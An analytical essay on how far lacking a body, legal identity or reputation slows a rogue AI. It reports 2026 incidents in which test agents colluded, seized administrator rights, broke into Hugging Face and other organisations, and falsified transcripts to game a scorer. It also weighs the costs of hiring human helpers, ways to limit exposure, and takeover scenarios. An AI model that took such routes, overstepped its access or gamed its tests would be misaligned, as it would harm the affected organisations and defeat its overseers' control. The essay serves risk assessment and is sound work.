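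No government is likely to protect the computers a rogue AI runs on. If an arrested helper told police about a rogue AI, its developer and several governments would probably start looking for it. The AI might survive by running copies in different places. Even so, it would have more to lose from one helper talking to police than a Russian intelligence officer does.

An AI's main advantage is that it can make many attempts at once. North Korea needs one trained person for every few jobs, whereas an AI could apply for thousands of jobs and do the work itself. It would still need helpers, though not in proportion to the number of jobs. Chapman alone served workers at 309 companies using 68 identities, or between four and five companies per identity. An agent could also afford the helpers' cut in the Wang case, since it has no rent or food to pay for, although it would have to pay for computing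 power.

However, each extra helper adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has an independent 5 per cent chance of leading police to the wider operation. With 40 helpers, the chance that none does is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. Careful planning might limit how much each helper could reveal. A state with officers safe at home can accept a lot of exposure, so Russia may use more recruits than a cautious AI would want.

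The known cases are also a biased sample because they include only those that came to light, which makes the method look less effective than it is. When ICCT updated its data in February 2026, it added 29 incidents from the period its previous report had already covered, an increase of about a quarter on the earlier total of 110. The Chapman and Wang schemes each ran for about three years before they ended, and undiscovered schemes may have run for longer.

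But records also leave out early failures, which makes the method look more successful than it is. Prosecutors don't announce charges over a thousand rejected job applications, and somebody who ignores a Russian offer, or takes a small advance and does nothing, will rarely appear in a database of attacks. Estimating how often a stranger carries out a job would require knowing how many people the recruiters approached, and only the recruiters know that. The Leyton case is evidence that this kind of operation is possible, but not of how often it succeeds.

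The comparison with AI agents is strongest for remote work. North Korean workers have borrowed names and addresses for years at a moderate cost, and AI can already do much of the skilled part of their work. The comparison is also fairly strong for crude damage such as arson, where recruits burned a warehouse for a client they had never met. It is much weaker for physical work that needs care or practice, because the people recruited online in these cases mostly did simple tasks, often badly. A group of Serbians accused of vandalising Jewish and Muslim sites around Paris had reportedly received special training in Serbia first, even though their tasks included pouring paint and putting up stickers.

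## Routes that need no identity or body of the AI's own

The North Korean IT workers needed American helpers because employers wanted a name, an address and a bank account before they let anyone into their systems. An AI agent that is already inside, or that breaks in, can skip that stage.

A route is one way of completing a scenario, with its own steps and requirements. On some routes an agent needs no body, papers or reputation of its own, and doesn't have to hire anyone who has them. Its owner may have given it access to her accounts, it may be running inside the company that built it, or it may get into strangers' systems. All three happened in 2026, though none of the agents caused anything close to a catastrophe.

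### Delegated access

When Amina lets an agent pay the bakery's suppliers, she lends it her legal identity. If she also lets it send email from her address, she lends it her social standing, because a miller who has dealt with her for years will probably act on a message from that address without questioning it. She also has a reason to set loose limits, since an agent that asks her to approve every order saves her little time.

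An agent with a user's account can do more than the user intended. TNW's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes an agent that exceeded its task on an Australian gym's booking system by removing another customer from a waiting list. The gym's software apparently did not check whether one customer's account was allowed to change another customer's booking. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney thinks liability could fall on the user, the developer of the agent software, the developer of the AI model or even the operator of the vulnerable system.

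An official or a bank manager who delegates her work to an AI hands over much more than a place on a gym's waiting list. Uuk and colleagues distinguish "active" loss of control, in which an AI system gets round human oversight, from "passive" loss of control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to oversee. The AI would not need a passport, since the people who hold the relevant offices would still sign the documents. Uuk and colleagues left the passive kind out of their evidence review, so their verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" covers only the active kind.

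### Inside the developer's own systems

A developer trains and tests its models on hardware it has already paid for. A misaligned model there wouldn't need to rent computing power or pass a supplier's checks. It would be much like the insider in the RAND table, whose access makes up for a lack of money.

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents that misused the company's research systems for weeks before and after they attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. In one note, an agent asked whether anyone had a particular file. On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the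 test.

The store crashed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Within days, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. On 19 July, some gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This triggered an alert that led the company to shut down the test.

The agents did open accounts during these weeks. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but these were on its own systems, where a program with administrator rights can create another administrator account without proof of identity.

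The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. A model with a longer-term aim might leave fewer traces, or do nothing suspicious until it had a good opportunity. The case is therefore better evidence of how much a model running inside a developer can access, and how slowly staff may react, than of what a model would try to achieve there.

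Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, also investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. Agents had researched ways to falsify transcripts because they expected the test's automated scorer to check them for signs of cheating. METR believes OpenAI had never set up that check.

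OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This finding and the preceding one may concern different records. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers.

A model trying to escape correction could do serious damage without leaving its developer's systems. It might, for example, weaken the safety tests for its successor or interfere with the successor's training. The developer's staff would then release the successor themselves, under the company's name.

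### Access to other people's systems

#### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single server to administrator-level control in several parts of the system in less than 13 hours.

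OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents got in through other people's accounts, using login credentials that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. OpenAI (2026) also lists four accounts on four other services that the agents entered in the same way, one of which they used to store data. It mentions free public web tools but no purchases or hired people.

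The attack's recruits were other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) explains that one agent set up the message board and, as its computing budget ran down, passed its work to a successor with a bigger budget, which assigned jobs to the rest. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. According to the post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator had expected a single initial agent or a test designed for teams, but found 1,200 separate agents that had organised themselves.

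A human ringleader would need money, trust or a shared cause to recruit 700 helpers. These agents ran on two models and many had the same problem to solve, so none of them had to persuade a stranger to help, though they would lose that advantage on any job that needs a human.

Hugging Face could not at first tell whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when the two companies compared their findings and saw the same stolen credentials in both investigations. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers, a clue that an AI running on anonymous servers would not have left.

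#### Three organisations and Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

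In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. In each run, it recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In another run, an internal research model broke into a different company and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic mentions no new account, purchase or hire in any of these five runs.

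The sixth run is the most informative about legal identity. Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package on a public registry. Opening an account there required an email address, and the email service required a phone number. The model found no free number and tried several ways to get the money for one, but failed. It then found a free email service that let it sign up. It opened two accounts but bought nothing and hired nobody.

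The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

Even a phone number requirement stopped one of the most capable models of the time until it came across a supplier that didn't require one. A buyer of computing power can similarly look for a provider with laxer checks. The episode also suggests that an agent with no money is in a weak position to make even tiny purchases.

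AISI, the UK institute whose tests that summer included the attempt to pressure an open-source maintainer, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's rate was roughly one in 23,500. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. An estimate of how often agents take unsanctioned actions would need to specify the conditions.

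#### The Medicare statistics portal

Nobody asked the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website to hack anything, whereas the developers in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests had asked the models to do so. On 18 June 2026, the agent was researching public spending on medicines and went to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way round the refusals and reached both public and non-public files. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page adds that it wrote files to an internal server.

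OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has mentioned the agent opening an account, buying anything or hiring anyone. The agent didn't need an identity to reach the portal, which was on the public internet.

The government learned of the intrusion only on 10 September, twelve weeks later, when OpenAI told it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants investigators to examine why the government's own systems missed it. Anthropic managed to reach two of its victims, and neither organisation had noticed a break-in.

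### How such access ends

Whoever owns an account or a machine can usually take it back. Amina, for example, can cancel her agent's card. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work of the whole family of models behind the attack and locked away their stored parameters.

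Taking access back can be slow and incomplete, though. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access. On 29 July, six days after the shutdown, OpenAI discovered another version from the same family still in light use.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping its own test. To survive discovery, a rogue AI would need a copy of itself running elsewhere. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself to outside computers in any of its incidents. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence that AI systems can replicate themselves as "speculative", because the two studies they found have conflicting results. Both tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models that broke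 into Hugging Face.

Stolen servers would be a poor place to run a model for long in any case. A leading model might need eight servers, and at the rent assumed earlier, their owner would lose about $3,800 a day in income and would probably investigate. An intruder that occasionally reads files can go unnoticed for months, as in Australia, but a model that uses expensive hardware around the clock is much harder to miss.

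An agent that controls software is also limited by what the connected equipment can do. An agent in a factory's systems might halt the production line or ruin a batch, but it couldn't put up a new building, and the line can't make anything unless someone delivers the materials. The range of equipment that agents can operate is growing. Anthropic has opened a research preview of a standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, starting with scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers. But staff on site can still unplug a misbehaving machine. Holding territory is harder still. An AI could lock every electronic door in a building, but it would have no one inside to resist police who forced one open.

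### Which scenarios can finish this way

| Scenario | Can an AI finish it on these routes? | Where people or places come in |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing or publishing secrets | Yes | Nowhere, once the files are out |
| Corrupting a developer's next model | Yes, if nobody notices | Staff train and release the model without knowing |
| Taking over decisions that people delegate | Yes | Officeholders keep approving the decisions |
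| Disrupting a service that runs on software, such as payments | Yes, for a time | Staff can restore the service, sometimes by hand |
| Stealing money | Yes for cryptocurrency | Spending large sums usually involves a checked account |
| Surviving for years outside the developer | Doubtful | A secure site needs an owner, and hardware needs repairs |
| Making a physical weapon | No | Someone must obtain materials, do the manual work and assemble the parts |
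| Seizing and holding territory | No | Someone, or some machine, must keep other people out |

The scenarios an AI can finish alone are mostly those in which the harm consists of information or decisions. Service disruption is the hardest to classify because the damage depends on how long the service stays down. An hour without electricity is a nuisance, but a month could kill many people. To cause a long outage, an agent that got into the control software would have to keep engineers from restoring the supply, and they can go to the equipment in person.

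These routes could cover part of some scenarios. An agent inside a company's purchasing system could order goods in the company's name without a legal identity of its own. But the goods would arrive at the company, where somebody would sign for them and might ask who had ordered them.

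## How much the missing attributes raise the threshold

An AI agent that orders goods through a company's purchasing system doesn't have to show a passport, but somebody still has to sign for the delivery. Most scenarios contain an obstacle like this, but at different points, so no single number can express how much a body or a passport helps a threat actor. For each scenario, an analyst has to compare the routes open to a human with those open to an AI and see how much harder the AI's best route is than the human's.

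### The easiest route

A route is as hard as its hardest step, because an actor who can manage that step can usually manage the easier ones. The capability threshold for a scenario is the difficulty of its easiest route, because an actor needs only one. Written out:

threshold = the minimum, over all routes, of the maximum difficulty of any step on that route

effect of the missing attributes = the AI's threshold − the human's threshold

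Suppose an actor wants a company's product designs and plans to get a remote job there. The table rates the difficulty of each step on an invented scale from 0 (almost anyone could do it) to 10 (nobody has done it yet).

| Step | Human | AI alone | AI with a hired helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a suitable job | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pass the employer's identity check | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Do the job well enough to keep it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
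| Copy the files unnoticed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hardest step | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The human needs an ability of 5, because doing the job is the hardest part. The AI alone needs 8, because it has to fool the employer without a legal identity, and this raises the threshold by three points. It can narrow that gap by paying someone to lend a name and address. Finding that person and keeping him loyal has a difficulty of 6, so the AI's threshold is still one point higher than the human's.

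If the actor could also break into the company's systems over the internet, and the hardest step of that route rated a 5 for both humans and AIs, the AI would take that route and the effect would disappear, even though the employer's check is just as strict. If that step rated a 7, the AI would do better to keep its helper, and the effect would stay at one point.

Leaving a route out of the analysis can only make the threshold look too high, and leaving out a step can only make it look too low. Analysts who start from human benchmarks can easily do both. They list the routes people have used, which may not include one that avoids passports because people had no reason to look for it. They also skip steps so easy for a person that nobody mentions them, like being at the shop to receive the router that Luna ordered for Andon Market.

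The hardest-step rule is still a simplification. An actor who has an 80 per cent chance at each of five independent steps completes all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a long route is harder than its hardest step alone. Ability also varies by task. An AI may write code like an expert but judge people like a beginner, and a careful analyst would rate those abilities separately, though this requires more guesswork.

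### Many errands and the risk of exposure

Hiring a helper counts as one step in the example. A plan that depends on dozens of errands needs a different calculation, because each errand may be easy, but so many of them make discovery likely. If each errand independently has a chance d of exposing the scheme, the probability that none of the n errands exposes it is (1 − d)^n.

| Chance of exposure per errand | All 10 errands stay hidden | All 50 errands stay hidden |
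|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |

If each errand carries a 2 per cent risk of exposure, the hirer has roughly even odds of staying hidden for 34 errands. At 5 per cent, that falls to 13. A more capable AI could lower the risk per errand by writing more plausible instructions and choosing workers better, but it would often gain more by finding a plan with fewer errands. For a plan with 50 errands at 5 per cent risk each, cutting the number of errands to 10 raises the odds of staying hidden from 8 to 60 per cent, while cutting the risk to 2 per cent raises them only to 36 per cent.

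The 2 and 5 per cent are illustrations, since the known cases are too biased a sample to supply the real figure.

Real errands aren't independent either. Suppose ten workers do five errands each, and each worker has a 5 per cent chance of talking and giving the scheme away. The chance that everything stays hidden is then 0.95^10, or 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under the formula for 50 separate errands. But a worker who talks can describe five errands, which may be enough for investigators to see what they have in common. Christina Chapman's laptops in Arizona were an extreme case, since a search of one house exposed the jobs that depended on them. Outside events can also raise the risk of every errand at once, for instance if a marketplace starts to screen its posts or newspapers warn people about AI hirers.

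The formula gives the chance that nothing goes wrong, but many schemes can survive a few mistakes. If only one exposure in five leads back to the hirer, an errand with a 5 per cent risk of exposure carries a 1 per cent risk of the hirer being found. A scheme of 50 errands would then have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving (0.99^50), even though two or three of the errands would typically come to light. Russia's sabotage campaign has continued through many arrests in roughly this way. A plan that depends on surprise is more fragile, because one worker who understands its purpose and reports it can end it.

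### Turning the effect into time

The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, offers a way to convert the effect from one point on an invented scale into months. An estimate in months is more useful to a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success to the time people took. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Because the horizon measures difficulty, an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to complete a two-hour task.

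Frontier models' time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR describes the growth by its doubling time. If the missing attributes mean an AI must handle longer tasks than a human benchmark suggests, the delay is the number of extra doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time.

Suppose an AI with a bank account and a name could carry out a theft if it could handle four-hour tasks, but an AI without them would need to handle 16-hour tasks because it would also have to plan a way around the lack. The difference is two doublings of the task horizon, which means a delay of eight months if horizons double every four months, or 14 months if they double every seven. METR (2026) gives an average doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while estimates for recent models are close to four. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites 3.6 months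 from the news site The Information, which would make the delay about seven months.

#### How far to trust the conversion

The doubling time is the more reliable part of the calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would change an eight-month delay by less than a month. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that matters less here because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor turns four and 16 hours into about nine and 37, which are still two doublings apart.

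Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A conversion based on doublings is more reasonable for tasks of several hours, which would include most of the planning in a serious scenario.

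METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its suite. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

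A week-long time horizon doesn't mean an AI could do a week's work recruiting accomplices. The tasks behind the horizon mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR warns that most jobs involve dealing with other people. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which includes that none of the tasks involves other autonomous agents and very few punish mistakes. An AI trying to borrow somebody's name would have to deal with that person throughout, and one mistake could alert the police.

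In its November update, METR tested some work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the skills that make up for a missing reputation improve more slowly than coding, the delay would be longer than eight months.

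The hirer must also be reliable. If each of fifty errands carries a 2 per cent risk of exposure, the chance that all of them stay hidden is only 36 per cent, so the hirer would need to be right about 98 or 99 times in a hundred. METR publishes time horizons for 50 and 80 per cent success but not for 99 per cent, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short. It expects the trend to be similar.

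Agents manage much shorter tasks outside the test suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The usual benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the OpenAI figure, a gap of about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. The uncertainty about what AI systems can already do is therefore larger than the two doublings in the example. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

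According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models (25 per cent). All of these are technical tasks inside a company that wants the agents to succeed.

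The number of doublings is the weakest part of the conversion, because nobody has measured how many a missing passport adds to the threshold. An evaluator could try to measure this in a simulated world by giving one group of agents a bank account and a human assistant, making another group find their own, and recording how capable a model has to be to succeed in each group.

#### A faster pace and a shorter delay

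The same two doublings would take less time if AI progress speeds up. A METR investigation published on 5 November, covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam notes that a rise of about five points on a similar index has accompanied each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. If horizons sped up as much as the scores, an eight-month delay would shrink to about four months, or between three and five across METR's range. This could exaggerate the effect, because the four-month doubling time may already include part of the speed-up.

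METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. The evidence is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data.

Some delays don't shrink when models improve. A smarter AI can plan a delivery in a second, but the lorry takes as long as before, and a hired person still has to sleep. If progress became very fast, waiting for people and goods would account for most of the disadvantage of lacking a body.

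How much eight months matters depends on how soon one expects the danger. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, forecasts a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mother Jones quotes a similar warning from him but treats it as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. Eight months could be most of the time available for improving security on Christiano's timetable, but would hardly matter if the danger were decades away. Adding eight months to a published forecast would usually be a mistake, though, because the forecaster may already have allowed for the AI's lack of a body.

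### What an AI has that a human lacks

The comparison so far covers only what the AI lacks. An AI also has advantages that can make some steps easier for it than for the human benchmark.

A rogue AI with enough computing power can run many copies of itself, which a human expert can't do. The copies help most with work they can divide or retry. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. A thousand job applications can be divided in the same way, but the work of winning over one particular caretaker can't. The copies also share weaknesses, so once a bank learns to recognise one copy's forged applications, it can probably recognise the other copies' too.

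An AI works all 168 hours of the week, while an employee typically works about 40, so a single copy gets roughly four times as many working hours, even before accounting for its speed. This advantage shrinks whenever the next step depends on a person.

No court can jail an AI, so the threat of prison would not deter it, though it would still deter any people the AI hires. But an AI can lose its servers, and its developer may be able to shut down its other copies, as OpenAI did with the models that attacked Hugging Face. A rogue AI with plans for the future might want to avoid being shut down as much as a criminal wants to avoid prison.

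Finally, having a body makes a human easier for the police to find. Neighbours remember a face and cameras record a car. Detectives arrested the men behind the Leyton fire within five months, whereas Hugging Face could not at first tell whose agents had broken in, although the agents were running on a well-known company's computers. An AI may face a lower risk of exposure than a human for any step it does entirely by itself.

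In the worked example, suppose copies of the AI could search for security flaws in parallel, so that the break-in rated a 4 for the AI but still a 5 for the human. The AI's threshold would then be one point below the human's, and it would need less ability than the benchmark suggests despite lacking a body and a passport.

### Five scenarios

The table applies the method to a rogue AI with no human sponsor. "Small" means the missing attributes probably raise the threshold by less than one doubling of task length, and "moderate" means one to three doublings. "Large" means more than three, or that extra skill may not be enough without a willing person with the right job or training. These boundaries are rough, and no experiment supports the exact figures.

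| Scenario | Where the lack matters | Effect on the threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud to raise funds | Receiving and spending ordinary money | Small | Mostly evidence, from fraudsters who work at a distance |
| Independent survival outside the developer | Paying for hardware, then keeping a safe site | Moderate for months, large for years | Evidence on suppliers' checks, judgement on the rest |
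| Biological attack | Skilled manual work and restricted supplies | Large | Evidence on manual work, judgement on recruitment |
| Coup | Getting soldiers and officials to obey | Large | Judgement |
| Takeover from inside a laboratory | Keeping hold of the computers after discovery | Small before discovery, large after it | Evidence on access, judgement on what follows |

The evidence is strongest for fraud because people have committed it remotely for years under the same handicaps. North Korean workers used other people's names and addresses in exchange for a modest share of their wages, and criminals move billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The main doubt is whether a rogue AI could start with no money, since a capable Claude model failed to raise enough money to buy a phone number. But that model was trying to finish a test, and an agent set on fraud could first look for work that pays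 in cryptocurrency.

Survival is harder to rate because it depends on how much computing power the AI needs. Running on a few servers for a few months would require money and a supplier that doesn't ask many questions, and such suppliers exist. Over several years, the chance of discovery accumulates, as it does with errands. If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of losing its site in any month, its chance of keeping the site is about 54 per cent for one year and 16 per cent for three. Extra sites would improve those odds, but each one needs another supplier or helper.

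The rating for a biological attack rests on the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which most novices failed with or without AI help, so better models might lower it. An AI agent that recruited someone already qualified would not have to teach them, but almost everyone with the training would refuse or call the police. The rating does not apply to a terrorist who uses an AI, because he already has hands and identity documents. In that case, what matters is how much the AI adds to his skill.

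A coup relies on standing more than any other scenario in the table. Military plotters usually command troops who already obey them, and no one has shown that an AI could get the same obedience in its own name. Impersonating a commander on a video call would probably work only briefly. An AI working for a general would lack nothing important, because he would supply the standing. It might even reduce the number of officers he had to win over by doing their planning and communications, so the rating in that case would be small or even negative.

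Agents inside a laboratory have already gained administrator rights and used them for weeks, without identity papers or hired help. This is real evidence that agents can get access, but whether a model could turn access into lasting control is a judgement, because staff ended every such incident so far by shutting something down, and the models involved weren't trying to take over anything. A model that altered its successor's training might not need to survive discovery, as long as nobody noticed before the successor was in use.

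### Karnofsky and his critics

Holden Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AI copies defeat humanity, doesn't fit any single row, because its AIs start inside a company and later need a site of their own. In his Cold Takes essay, he suggests that they might not need to recruit anyone at first. They could exploit flaws in the company's servers to appear to be doing profitable work while using the servers as their headquarters, and the company would keep paying the electricity bill. Later, the AIs might build up enough weapons and allies that people would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries, and then the AIs wouldn't need a court to protect their title to the land.

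In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that arguments like this give too much weight to intelligence. In their view, power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and people can limit a system's power however intelligent it is. They recommend familiar measures such as audits, monitoring, and giving each program only the access its task requires. They also expect organisations to hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones.

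Narayanan and Kapoor claim that skill alone can't complete some steps on a route, so a very able AI might be no closer to completing them than a mediocre one. The incidents of 2026 support them on physical and legal steps. No agent has bought a building or kept a server against its owner's wishes, and owners ended each intrusion by taking back access. On computers, however, skill did give agents access. They found exposed passwords and unknown flaws and entered systems without authorisation. Limits on access protect people only if somebody acts when an AI crosses them, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after monitoring raised an alert.

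Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiment in which Claude raised over three times as much for charity as professional canvassers is some evidence against this, although the sums were tiny. If the prediction is wrong for riskier requests, an AI could use its skill to get people's help, which would close much of the gap between its ability and its power.

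Other critics object that Karnofsky leaves out politics. Governments would see human-level AI as a military asset and compete for the chips, territory and raw materials it needs. They might seize or attack a rival's systems long before any copies of the AI organised themselves. It is also not obvious that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use in a year. A company that suddenly gained a million staff would need to create jobs and find managers for them, and new products would still have to go through factories, trials and regulators.

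Karnofsky answers part of this. He grants that a balance of power between companies and states is a reasonable reply to many stories about military technology, but he thinks it fails if the AIs on every side share goals that differ from humans' and coordinate. The Hugging Face attack shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without a manager. However, those agents ran on two models from one developer, and many were trying to pass the same test. Cooperation between a Chinese model and an American one, trained separately and guarded by rival armies, is a much bigger assumption.

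Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose estimates supplied Karnofsky's computing figures, relies on a different argument. In remarks that Mother Jones quotes, she expects AI systems that have gone through a feedback loop of AI improving AI to develop novel weapons quickly and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". If she is right about their abilities, a handicap of two doublings would hardly slow them down. But they would still need people or machines to build the first weapon, so her forecast depends on how quickly they could get factories or robots to work for them.

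Political competition might even provide that help. A government afraid of falling behind could put its most capable AI in a site with its own power supply, a legal owner, armed guards, and workers used to following instructions they couldn't discuss with outsiders. An AI that deceived those workers would already have the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes.
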